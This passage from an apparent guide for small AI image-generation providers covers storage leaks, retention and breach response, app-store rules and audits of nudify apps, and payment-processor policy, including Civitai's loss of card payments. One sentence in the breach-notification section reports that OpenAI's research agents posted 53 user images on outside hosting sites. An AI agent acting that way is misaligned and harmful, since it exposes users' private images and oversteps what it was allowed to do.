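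In October 2026 Cybernews reported that 302.ai, which resells access to other firms' models, had left 17.6 million files in an open Microsoft storage bucket. The files totaled 22.7 terabytes, nearly all of it images, video and audio, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Customers of all three of the largest cloud companies have now made this mistake, so choosing a different host will not prevent it.

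Logs can reveal as much as pictures. Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt, left 116 gigabytes of logs on an open server, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. The logs contained prompts and login tokens, the codes that keep a customer logged in. A stranger with a working token may be able to enter the account without a password.

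Cybernews has also examined 38,630 Android apps that advertise AI features. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* reports that 72 per cent of them had at least one secret, such as an access key, written into their code. Many such keys open nothing private, so this is not the share of apps that leaked pictures. Open storage was much rarer, but SC Media reports hundreds of public buckets that may have exposed more than 200 million files. Another 285 databases required no login, and some showed signs of an earlier intrusion. The study covered apps of every kind and gives no separate rate for image generators.

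Sophos' *Private photos leaked by PhotoSquared's unsecured cloud storage* describes the same problem in an older photo app, whose storage bucket had neither a password nor encryption.

### Keeping strangers out

The basic protection is a private bucket with expiring links. It works like this:

1. The customer's browser asks the provider's server for a picture.
2. The server checks that this customer owns it.
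3. The server creates a link containing the file's name, an expiry time perhaps ten minutes away, and a signature, which is a code it calculates from the name and the time with a secret key.
4. The storage system repeats the calculation. It sends the picture only if the signatures match and the time has not passed.

A customer can't edit a link to reach someone else's picture, because changing the file name invalidates the signature. The large cloud companies all offer signed links, and a developer can add them to a simple site in about a day. Anyone who receives a copied link can use it until it expires, and the customer can still save the picture. The provider must also make sure that its delivery network, which keeps copies of files close to users, stops serving them once the link expires.

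Separate keys limit the damage when one of them leaks. A small service could divide access like this:

| Who holds the key | What it allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app or web page | No direct access; it asks the server for links | Reading storage |
| Web server | Saving uploads; creating links to single files | Listing or deleting files |
| GPU server | Reading the photo for the current job; saving the result | Opening evidence of abuse |
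| Clean-up program | Deleting expired files | Opening them |
| Two trained employees | Opening evidence of abuse | Opening it without leaving a record |

The phone app should not contain a storage key, because anyone can take an app apart and read its code. The security company Trend Micro found such a key in Wondershare RepairIt, a photo-editing app. The key gave access to users' photos, which Wondershare had said it did not store.

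An API key that is harmless when issued can become dangerous later. Developers long treated certain Google keys only as identifiers for services such as maps, but researchers found that some could also give access to Google's Gemini models. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports 32 of these keys in 22 popular apps. A provider should restrict each key to the one service it is used for.

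The service should also test whether outsiders can open its stored images. After each release, an employee can log out and try to open a test picture, and then the bucket itself, without a signed link. A short program can repeat the test every day and send an alert if either one opens. Rudgers (2026), in *When Apps Expose User Data*, argues for continuous checks because settings change after launch. Rudgers works for a company that sells such checks, but the reasoning is sound, and a tiny service can write its own.

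Researchers who find a security flaw need a way to report it. The security.txt web standard lets a provider list a contact address at a fixed place on its site. Messages to that address should reach two people, including at weekends. The provider can also promise not to sue anyone who reports a flaw in good faith, and ask researchers not to download users' files. If several companies share a product, as with MagicEdit, the security.txt file should name the one that controls the storage.

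### How long to keep pictures

A leak cannot expose a photo that the provider has already deleted. The Video AI Art Generator bucket held about 1.9 million uploads, an average of roughly 1,900 a day since the launch. If the app had deleted each upload after 24 hours, a visitor would have found about 1,900 uploads, or 0.1 per cent of the total. With a 30-day limit, the visitor would have found about 58,000.

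Short retention protects less if the bucket stays open for long and someone keeps returning to it. If users upload r files a day, the service keeps each file for R days and the bucket is exposed for E days, that person could collect up to r(R + E) files. For the same app, 24-hour retention and a two-month exposure would give about 118,000 files, which is still only 6 per cent of what the app had kept.

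Storage is so cheap that a provider has little financial reason to delete anything. At a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 12 terabytes costs around $240 a month. Deletion therefore has to be automatic, and it has to include backups.

A photo that a provider deletes may later be needed as evidence. Suppose a schoolgirl discovers a faked nude of herself three weeks after a classmate made it. If the service has deleted the source photo, the result and the record of the job, it cannot tell the police which account was responsible or ban the classmate. But if it keeps every customer's photos for years in case the police ask, a leak could expose all of them.

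A small provider can avoid most of this conflict by keeping a record of each job for longer than the pictures. The record needs the account number, the time, the prompt, and perceptual hashes of the upload and the result. When the girl goes to the police, the police can calculate a hash of the fake with the same free software and send only that hash to the service. The service compares it with its records and finds the job, even if a messaging app has compressed the picture. Heavy cropping could prevent a match, and the record identifies the account, not the person who used it. At about a kilobyte each, three months of records for a service that makes 10,000 pictures a day would take less than a gigabyte.

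Job records are sensitive too. MyLovely.AI, an AI girlfriend service, suffered a breach that exposed email addresses and about 113,000 explicit prompts, including nearly 70,000 that could be linked to particular user IDs. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* warns that this could lead to blackmail. The stolen data apparently also included the company's moderation reports. A provider should therefore keep names and email addresses in a separate database from the job records, encrypted with a different key, and join the two only for a specific investigation.

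The law doesn't set most of these periods, but a general art generator could start with the following.

| What the service stores | When to delete it | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photo | When the job ends, or within 24 hours | A filter or a person has flagged it |
| Finished picture | After 30 days, unless the customer chooses to save it | As above |
| Picture the customer deletes | Hide it at once; erase it after 14 days | Someone reports it in that time |
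| Job record with hashes | After 90 days | An investigation is under way |
| Record of who opened which files | After a year | A leak is under investigation |
| Reported CSAM and related files | When the legal preservation period ends | The police ask for longer |

The 14-day delay stops an offender from destroying evidence by pressing "delete". It also means that innocent customers' pictures stay stored for two weeks after they think the pictures are gone, so the privacy policy has to explain the delay.

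The service has to move flagged pictures out of ordinary storage before the nightly deletion, and it returns them to the normal deletion schedule if a moderator finds nothing wrong. The evidence store stays small. If the example service confirms ten abusive pictures a day and keeps five files for each, the store will hold about 18,000 files after a year, compared with the 3.65 million pictures the service made that year.

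Keeping job records for ninety days is a compromise. A victim who comes forward after six months will find no record, but keeping records longer would put every other customer at more risk. A service that forbids photo uploads could reasonably choose a shorter period.

### The first hours after a leak

The instinct of a frightened founder is to delete everything. That prevents a second leak, but it also destroys the evidence of what strangers could see and of any crimes that users committed. The provider should lock the storage instead:

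1. **Close access.** Block public access for the whole cloud account and clear the copies on the delivery network. Check every other bucket, including those of other products, since the same developer probably set them up in the same way.
2. **Stop all automatic deletion.** Save the access logs, the history of the settings and the researcher's message, with times.
3. **Replace the keys.** Cancel any key or login token that appeared in the exposed files and log everyone out.
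4. **Work out what was there.** Count files from the database instead of opening them, and establish when the bucket became public.
5. **Thank the researcher.** Confirm that the storage is closed, and ask what they opened and whether they kept any of it.

Access logs are the only good evidence of whether anyone else accessed the stored images. Amazon's storage does not record individual downloads unless the customer has turned this on, so a provider has to do so before a leak happens. Without logs, an unusually high bill may suggest that someone copied a lot of data. At about 9 cents per gigabyte of outgoing data, a full copy of a 12-terabyte bucket would add roughly $1,100 to the bill. A full copy of the GenNomis bucket would have added about $4, which is too little to notice.

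A company without access logs should admit that it does not know whether anyone accessed the exposed files. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had accessed 302.ai's files, but outside researchers cannot normally see who else has visited a bucket, so this is only mildly reassuring.

If the bucket might contain CSAM, staff should run hash matching and classifiers over it before anyone browses the files. Any CSAM that a trained person confirms goes through the normal reporting and preservation procedure. Outside security consultants can usually work from the logs and a list of file names, and nobody should send them the images. Once staff have separated the evidence, the remaining files can return to their deletion schedule.

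### Telling people

British and EU data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A leak of intimate pictures from a publicly accessible storage bucket is very unlikely to qualify for that exception. The company can send an incomplete notice and add details later. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the EU deadline to 96 hours, but a provider that notifies within 72 hours will meet either deadline. American states have their own laws, many of which define personal information as a name combined with other data, such as a card or identity number, so a leak of pictures alone may fall outside some of them. A company that promised not to store photos may still face a complaint for deceiving its customers.

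After a leak, users need to know which of their files were exposed, for how long, whether their names were attached, and what to do if someone tries to blackmail them. The notification email should have a discreet subject line, since other people may see the inbox.

A provider can warn affected users individually only if it can work out whose images leaked. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its research agents had posted 53 user images on outside image-hosting sites and that it could not trace the images to individuals (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online*, 2026). Removing every link between images and accounts protects users from blackmailers, but it also prevents these warnings. If the provider instead keeps images and account details in separate databases, it can match them when it needs to.

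Many of the people in the pictures are customers, but others, such as a woman whose colleague uploaded her photo, have no account and are harder to reach. The provider should not ask the colleague to pass on the warning, because he may be the person abusing her. If the files contain her name and workplace, as some did at Secret Desires, the provider can find her, but it should first ask the police or a victim support organisation how to approach her. The message should not include the picture.

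For everyone else, a public notice is usually the only option, and EU law allows one when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. The notice can include a form where a person can submit the hash of a photo she thinks someone used. Staff compare it with the hashes of the exposed files and tell her the result. This will find copies of that photo, but not other pictures of her.

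The published account should give the dates, the number and kinds of files, the cause, what the company can and cannot determine from its logs, and what it has changed. A provider that decides to close should leave that page and a contact address online for at least a year. When GenNomis took down its websites, people who feared that their photos were in the bucket lost the most obvious place to ask.

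## Meeting the app stores' rules

A provider that offers its service as a phone app normally needs Apple's or Google's approval before the app appears in the store. Either company can remove the app later, and Apple can also close the developer account the provider uses to publish all its apps. A service that runs only as a website avoids these rules, and Apple's *App Review Guidelines* recommend the web to developers whose ideas don't suit the App Store. But many people look for photo tools in an app store first, so a provider that stays out will lose customers.

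### What both stores require

Apple bans pornographic material. In October 2026 it stated that the ban includes apps that generate nudity or sexually explicit images (quoted in Tsai, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, 2026). A provider that lets users generate adult images on its website therefore has to leave that feature out of its iPhone app.

Apple lets an app show incidental adult content from a web-based service if the app hides it by default and the user turns it on through the website. This exception is for material that the service's users have posted. Relying on it for an app that makes nudes on request would be risky.

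Google's policy on AI-generated content covers images and video made from text, image or voice prompts. It requires developers to prevent their apps from generating forbidden material, including anything that exploits children. Google also states on a help page that developers are responsible for what their apps generate, so a small provider can't blame the company whose model it uses.

| Requirement | Apple | Google |
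|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No pornography or nudification | No sexual content or nudification |
| Filtering | Filter objectionable material that users post | Prevent the model from generating forbidden material |
| Reports | A way to report content, and timely responses | A reporting button inside the app; use the reports to improve moderation |
| Abusive users | The ability to block them | Separate rules for apps where users interact |
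| Description | No hidden features; describe each new one to reviewers | No promotion of inappropriate uses |
| Age rating | Answer the rating questions honestly | Answer the rating questions honestly |
| Contact | Published details that work | A working developer contact |

Apple's requirements for filtering, reporting and blocking apply to apps with user-generated content, a category that fits a public gallery better than a private generator. A private generator should still meet them, because it needs an output filter and a way to ban people anyway. The report button should appear beside every finished picture and automatically send the job number, so that a moderator can find the prompt and source photo without asking the user.

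Apple also holds developers responsible for other companies' code in their apps, including advertising networks. The developer of a free photo editor could therefore get into trouble for an ad they never saw, such as one for a nudify app. The developer can block adult and dating categories in the network's settings and check the ads on an ordinary phone from time to time.

The age rating should reflect what the app can make, regardless of what its developer intended. An editor that accepts any photo and has no nudity filter is unsuitable for a 13-year-old, even if its store page shows only birthday cards. Adding the filter is better than raising the rating, because both stores ban the sexual output at any age rating.

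The stores' rules also cover how an app is promoted elsewhere. Context found four apps that looked like harmless photo editors in Apple's store while their makers advertised them on Facebook and Instagram as tools for removing women's clothes from photos. Apple can remove an app for misleading marketing anywhere, and Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google updates AI app guidelines* reports that Google removes apps promoted for inappropriate uses. A provider that pays affiliates or hires an advertising agency should approve their advertisements before they run.

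### Apple's changes in 2026

Apple tightened its guidelines twice in 2026. In June it expanded developers' duties to provide age-appropriate experiences and remove user content that breaks the rules, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Apple may now keep an app with content violations out of the store until its developer demonstrates improvements. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) adds that Apple may remove an app whose developer has no compliance plan for such violations. A sensible start for a two-person company would be a page stating who reads reports, how quickly they respond and what the filters block.

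The second set of changes came on 16 October. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes two that affect image generators. Rule 1.2, on user-generated content, now explicitly covers non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including images made with AI, and requires apps to prevent it as well as remove it. A new rule, 2.5.19, forbids "bait-and-switch" apps, which present one purpose to Apple's reviewers and reveal another after approval. Apple can expel their makers from its Developer Program, the membership that lets a company publish in the store.

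Tsai, a software developer who writes about Apple, doubts that the new wording will help much, because Apple said in its announcement that its rules already banned such apps. But the change makes the duty clearer for honest developers. Before October, someone who built a private face-swap app could have concluded that Apple's rules on user content applied only to social networks.

### Review, removal and appeal

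A developer submits a finished app with a description, an age rating and notes for the reviewer. Apple asks for a working demo account and for the provider's servers to be on, so that reviewers can try the features, including paid ones. It rejects vague descriptions of new features. For an image generator, the notes could explain which uploads the app accepts, what its filters refuse and how to report a picture. If the provider plans to introduce a feature to a few customers at a time, a common practice, it should tell Apple in advance, because the feature may otherwise look hidden.

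Users, journalists or officials can complain about an app after it has been approved. Apple has a public page for reporting apps, and Google also investigates reports. Either company may ask the developer to fix the problem, remove the app or end the developer's account. Losing the account is far worse for a small provider than losing one app, because its other apps disappear from the store too.

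The developer of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, described facing this penalty in a post on Apple's developer forum, *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*. Section 3.2(f) of Apple's developer agreement covers dishonest conduct. In a notice dated 25 January 2026, Apple accused the company of repeatedly breaking the guidelines "in an attempt to evade the review process". The developer had appealed to Apple's App Review Board and asked other developers what else it could do. The post gives only the developer's side of the dispute.

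Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's App Review department, has criticised how Apple uses this section. In posts that Tsai quotes, he says he wrote the guidelines and deliberately kept them vague, so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not argue their way around the rules. He thinks this is fair only if reviewers then tell developers what they did wrong. In its letter to another AI photo developer, Apple named no app, version or date and included no screenshot.

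Shoemaker also says that a separate fraud team used to issue such terminations, and that App Review has issued them since about mid-2026. If so, the people a developer annoys by resubmitting an app may also decide whether that developer is dishonest. Shoemaker no longer runs App Review, so he is judging its current procedures from outside.

Apple has let developers appeal over perceived unfair treatment since 2021, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2021). Google also accepts appeals. A small provider improves its chances by keeping every version it submits, every message from the store and the results of its own filter tests. It should also fix the whole problem before resubmitting, since repeated small changes may look like an attempt to find out what reviewers will miss. A website where customers can still log in will keep the service running during an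 appeal.

### The Tech Transparency Project's tests

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, tested the two stores three times in 2026. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* and People of Color in Tech's *100-Plus “Nudify” Apps Found On Apple’s App Store And Google Play* (2026) report the results of the January test, and PetaPixel's *Apple and Google Direct Users to AI ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) covers the April one.

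| Test | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 705 million | $117 million | 28 by Apple, several by Google |
| April 2026 | 18 at Apple, 20 at Google | 483 million | $122 million | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
| October 2026 | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Some by each company; no totals announced |

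The April report, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, found that the stores' search suggestions led to more such apps, and that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. The October test, reported in Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), examined what a child could reach. Researchers opened two Apple and two Google accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one account with each company. They entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned. Apple blocked five of the terms and Google blocked four.

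The researchers used AI-generated photos of women who do not exist. They asked photo editors and video generators to undress a woman, and face-swap apps to put her face on a naked body. From every account, they could download dozens of apps that complied, and both stores advertised such apps to the accounts.

Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that teen accounts with parental controls could download 24 nudify apps from Apple and 51 from Google, even though the accounts could install only apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and a parent account had to approve each download. Both stores base ratings on developers' own answers, so a parent who relied on the rating would have had no warning.

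The group's definition of a nudify app is broad enough to include general photo editors. Its search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and it counted an app if the app could make the picture, however the developer marketed it. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the tally also included apps that could put a woman in a bikini or lingerie.

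This definition suits a test of what children can reach, because a boy can misuse a general editor as easily as a dedicated nudify app. It is much less suited to measuring the nudify trade. Between April and October the number of apps grew less than fourfold, but their combined revenue grew 32-fold. The average app had earned about $3 million in the April test and $29 million in the October one. Popular general-purpose apps probably account for most of the increase, and their customers may have paid for ordinary portraits and video effects.

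The $3.9 billion is the apps' total revenue from all uses, but Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, treats it as revenue that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. The stores would earn only their commission, normally 15 to 30 per cent of a purchase, and nobody has established how much of that came from sexual images.

The definition is broad enough that a small provider's ordinary photo editor could appear on the next list of nudify apps if it lacks a nudity filter. The developer might learn of this from a journalist or a removal notice.

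Apple told the group that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review. Apple announced its October rule changes three days after the group asked it for comment, although the timing does not prove that the inquiry caused them. Google said it did not allow nudify apps, had suspended apps that broke its rules, and had restricted related searches. In April, neither company had explained how the apps were passing review.

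### An audit of face-swap apps

The Tech Transparency Project's tests show that unsafe apps are easy to find, but a more systematic audit gives a better idea of how common they are. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (2026), Daffalla, Chao and Zeng collected 420 apps by searching both stores for "face swap". They tested the 155 that worked and let users supply both a face and a body image. In each app, they tried to put the faces of four fictional clothed people on nude bodies. The four were a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman.

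| Result | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |
| Blocked some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) |

Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Android apps did better because Google already required generative apps to block forbidden content, while Apple had no such specific rule. The audit can't establish this, since the two stores attract different developers. Even if the rule helped, most of the Android apps did not comply with it. Repeating the audit now would show whether Apple's October changes have had any effect.

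The audit also tested whether reviewers could recognise unsafe apps from their store listings and terms of service. None of the store descriptions mentioned nudification, and neither an app's popularity nor its terms of service predicted whether it had a filter. Terms that required the consent of the people pictured made no measurable difference. Some apps warned users against uploading explicit pictures but made the swap anyway. The researchers had to pay to use the feature in 61 of the 109 apps that allowed every swap, so a reviewer who tried only the free version would have missed the problem.

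A provider can run the same test on its own app in an hour or two, using generated pictures of fictional adults. The pictures should include people with different skin tones, because half of the 16 apps with unreliable filters failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. One app with more than 100 million Android installations blocked three of the swaps and allowed the one with a dark-skinned man.

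### Why review misses hidden features

Review before release works best when the file a developer submits contains everything the app can do, which is rarely true of image generators. Among the tested face-swap apps, 81 had privacy policies that disclosed processing face data on a server, and 17 had policies that disclosed processing it on the phone. An app that uses a server sends it a photo and displays the result, so the developer can change the model, the filters or even whole screens without submitting a new version.

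In November 2026, the magazine WIRED showed how dishonest developers exploit this. It found more than 400 linked apps and web domains, many posing as everyday services such as language lessons or AI workout coaches. Under certain conditions, the apps loaded a hidden web page where users could turn photos of real people into sexual images and videos. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, told WIRED that each newly installed app contacted a server, which determined whether that user would see the sexual version.

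An Apple or Google reviewer could therefore test such an app thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Checking it again a month later might not help, because the server could keep showing the reviewer the harmless version. The stores can't simply ban apps from loading content from a server, since news, banking and shopping apps depend on it.

林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that AI Forensics identified 444 app records in the network, but the apps were not all available at once. On 11 September 2026, 27 were available from Google and 21 from Apple. Apple removed 19 after WIRED gave it the related web domains, and said the developers had replaced the web content after approval. Google had already removed most of the apps it hosted when WIRED contacted it, and did not comment.

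Removing apps one at a time does little against an operator who can publish dozens a week, as this network sometimes did. Researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had banned the operator in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). AI Forensics nevertheless counted more than 84,000 advertisements matching the network's pattern on Meta's platforms from January 2026 onwards.

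Store staff could better detect such apps by installing them through those advertisements, as customers do, and testing them without notice after release. Daffalla and colleagues recommend regularly testing a sample of image apps, because descriptions and terms reveal so little. They also want lawmakers to protect people who use generated nude images in good-faith testing. Three researchers tested 155 apps by hand, so companies as large as Apple and Google could test far more.

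Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but normally leaves installed copies on people's phones. Those copies continue to work as long as the developer's server responds to them. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps the stores had removed still worked on its test phones.

If a test or a complaint shows that an app can undress people, an honest provider that runs the model on a server can switch off the feature for everyone within minutes, without waiting for Apple to approve an update or for customers to install it. But the provider also has to repeat its filter tests whenever it changes the model, because the store's reviewers won't know about the change.

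### San Francisco's letters

In July 2026 San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu, whose office was already suing the operators of nudify sites, sent Apple and Google letters naming 13 nudify apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that he gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers. Most of the apps advertised themselves as face-swapping tools.

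American courts have often held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what others post, also protects app stores. Tsai (2026), in *San Francisco Demands Removal of Nudify Apps*, quotes an explanation of how Chiu hopes to avoid that defence by focusing on payments. Apple and Google process in-app purchases and keep part of the money, so he accuses them of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images. The letters are demands, and a court might reject this reasoning.

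Apple and Google removed some apps without court action. In a statement to 9to5Mac for *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, Apple said it had removed three of the eight apps and was terminating their developers' accounts. It was in contact with the developers of four others, who had to fix violations or face removal. The statement did not account for the eighth app. ChannelNews' *Apple and Google Face Demand to Remove AI ‘Nudify’ Apps* reports that both companies said they had removed many apps that broke their rules, including some that Chiu had named.

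The four developers whom Apple contacted had a chance to save their apps. A small provider in the same position needs someone to check daily for messages at the address it gave Apple, and a filter it can turn on quickly. If Chiu's argument succeeds, stores will have more reason to remove a questionable face-swap app before discussing it with the developer.

### Small developers and large ones

Apple says its ban on pornographic and nudify apps applies to all developers. Grok is the best-known evidence against equal treatment. AppleInsider reports that Apple threatened to remove xAI's app in January 2026 but actually removed at least 28 others, and Sherman notes that both stores still offered Grok in December. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* reports that three US senators who had asked for Grok's removal in January complained that the stores had acted much faster against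 apps the government called a risk to immigration officers.

Apple's rules are also more lenient towards social networks than specialised apps. A social network can carry some pornography if that is not its main purpose, an exception that doesn't cover an app built to make sexual images. This distinction is reasonable in itself, but it favours large companies, whose apps usually do many things.

Apple gave four of the developers in the San Francisco case time to make changes, so it does not always remove small developers' apps without a hearing. The face-swap audit found no link between an app's popularity and its safety. Large and small providers differ most clearly in how removal affects their business. A large company can keep earning money from its website and other products while it negotiates, but a small provider with a single app may have no way to reach new customers once its listing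 disappears, even if it later wins an appeal.

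## Keeping payment processing and other suppliers

A generation service that runs only as a website can ignore the app stores, but it still has to take payments. To accept cards, it must satisfy a chain of companies, any of which can refuse its business. Most small providers also rent GPUs, and some rent models, from firms that can withdraw them at short notice.

### How a card payment reaches the provider

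When a customer buys $10 of credit, the money passes through four companies:

1. The customer's bank, called the issuer, approves the payment and charges her account.
2. A card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, carries the request between the banks and sets the rules for everyone involved.
3. The acquirer, a bank on the seller's side, collects the money from the issuer. It answers to the network for every merchant it brings in.
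4. A payment processor such as Stripe runs the checkout and pays the provider, after taking its fee.

The card networks contract mainly with banks. If a merchant breaks a network's rules, the network fines the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, which normally recovers the money from the processor or the merchant under its own contract. A five-person company may be unable to pay, in which case the bank or the processor bears the loss. Acquirers also share a list, run by Mastercard, of merchants they have dropped for serious reasons. An entry usually lasts five years, so a provider that loses its account over illegal content may be unable to open one at another bank.

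Processors earn little from small providers. Stripe's standard fee in 2023 was 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents a payment, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. A service that sold 300 memberships a month at $10 each would pay Stripe $177 a month, much of which would go to the banks and the card network. Investigating one serious complaint could cost the processor more than it earns from the account in a month, so closing the account is usually cheaper.

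The networks also worry about their own liability. In July 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from CSAM on Pornhub and related sites, according to McGrady's *Court* (2026). The ruling does not establish that Visa did anything wrong, but it gives every company in the chain a reason to avoid similar customers.

### What the rules say about adult and AI-generated content

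Mastercard allows lawful adult content under strict conditions, which Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, announced on its behalf. The rules took effect in October 2021, and the acquirer has to certify that the merchant has working controls. The Paypers, a payments news site, and Segpay, a processor that specialises in adult businesses, describe the main duties of a site with user uploads:

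- accept uploads only from people whose age and identity it has checked against a government document;
- sign a written agreement with each uploader, who must keep written consent and proof of age for everyone pictured;
- review everything before publication;
- act on complaints within seven days, and bring in a neutral mediator if it refuses a removal request;
- send the acquirer a monthly report on complaints and removals.

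These rules suit video sites, which host footage of real people. They fit image generators poorly because an invented person has no identity document and cannot sign a consent form. The consent rule is clear for sexual images of real people, but few small services could meet it. Reviewing images before publication is also hard at scale, and Civitai would have needed more reviewers than it had staff. It is unclear what the review rule would require of a generator that keeps images private, since it publishes nothing.

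Visa later issued similar rules for sites whose users upload or generate content. The rules are in a guide for acquirers, according to the British website Melon Farmers, so a small provider may learn of a change only when its processor passes it on. Segpay itself received Visa's update about two months after its release.

Stripe is stricter than the card networks. Its list of prohibited businesses included pornography in 2023, and in January 2024 Stripe added AI-generated content that meets the same criteria, as 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* reported. A provider that allows sexual images therefore needs a different processor, even if all its content is lawful and Mastercard's rules permit it.

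Card networks do not seem to exclude all AI-generated adult content. Fanvue, a subscription site, accepts Visa and Mastercard and lets sellers post adult pictures of wholly invented characters, according to Sacra's *Fanvue Reaches 100M ARR With Synthetic Creators*. Its rival Fansly banned photorealistic AI content in June 2025. Fanvue may be easier for a bank to accept than an open generator because particular account holders sell the pictures, whereas any customer of an open generator can make one.

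It is often hard to tell which company in the payment chain made a decision. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games under pressure from payment companies. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied that the company had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts may be true, because a bank that can be fined under a vague rule has reason to forbid more than the card network asked it to.

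### How Civitai lost card payments

Civitai used Stripe in 2023, when it sold a $5 monthly membership. According to Civitai's *Paddle* (2024), the service switched to another provider in August 2024, adding PayPal and Alipay but losing several other payment methods.

Civitai (2025) wrote in an October 2025 post that payment processors had told it in January to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. The post does not name the processors, and none of them has published its own account. If Civitai's account is accurate, better moderation would not have satisfied the processors.

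Civitai tried to keep its sexual content by banning the kinds that worried processors most. In April it banned several more categories, including incest, self-harm, bodily excretions, guns pointed at people, and hypnosis and other "mind-altered states", according to 404 Media. In May it restricted and then banned likenesses of real people.

Civitai's concessions did not persuade its card processor to stay. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave customers three days' notice that they would no longer be able to use cards to buy Buzz, the site's credit, or renew a membership. The processor then left a day early without warning. Users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the bans, since they had failed to keep the processor. The company replied that specialist processors would not begin talks unless the bans were in place.

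Civitai expected card payments to return the following month. To raise money, it sold annual memberships and large packs of its Buzz credit before the deadline, and it later turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53 per cent. Revenue may have fallen by a different proportion, because people who pay in cryptocurrency may not spend the same amount as ordinary customers. Civitai had investors and said it had enough money for months, but a company like OpenDream, with a few hundred subscribers, would probably have closed.

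### Two sites, two currencies

Civitai brought back card payments in October 2025, using Stripe, on a separate site called Civitai Green that had no sexual content. The main site kept its adult material but did not take cards. To separate the money, Civitai divided its credit, called Buzz, by colour. Customers bought Green Buzz by card to use on the new site, while sexual images on the main site required Yellow Buzz. Users could no longer spend Blue Buzz, which they earned for free, on sexual images. Civitai said it made this last change partly for safety, because people had used free credit to test harmful requests against its filters.

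The separation was incomplete because users could still spend Blue Buzz on training LoRAs. Civitai classed this training as safe work, whatever people later made with the LoRAs. By October 2026 Civitai had partly closed this gap by charging non-members Yellow Buzz to train on mature images, according to Releasebot.

In *From Regex to Real-Time*, Civitai credits its moderation system for its agreement with Stripe, and says that compliance staff at its partners valued seeing the controls for themselves. The controls may have helped, but Stripe agreed to serve only Civitai Green, the site without sexual content, which suggests that removing that content mattered at least as much. Civitai had also blamed its difficulties on processors' unease about open model sharing, but model sharing alone did not deter Stripe, since Civitai Green offered the same models.

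In April 2026 Civitai's main address, civitai.com, became the site without sexual content, and the mature material moved to civitai.red. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* attributes the move largely to pressure from mainstream payment processors. The adult site has taken only cryptocurrency since the split, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page. Civitai's release notes for September 2026 warn that customers who deposit less than the minimum amount of cryptocurrency cannot get the money back.

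As of November 2026, both sites were still running, with shared accounts and many shared models. A creator can give a model a separate title, description and cover on each site, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content.

The adult site has also begun to relax its rules. In September 2026 it dropped its ban on sexual content involving mind-altered states, one of the bans Civitai had introduced for the card processors 17 months earlier. It kept its bans on drugs in sexual content and on non-consent. Civitai did not explain the change, but the site no longer takes cards, so it has less reason to keep the processors' rules. In October, however, both sites added an explicit ban on violence against minors.

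### Tensor.Art

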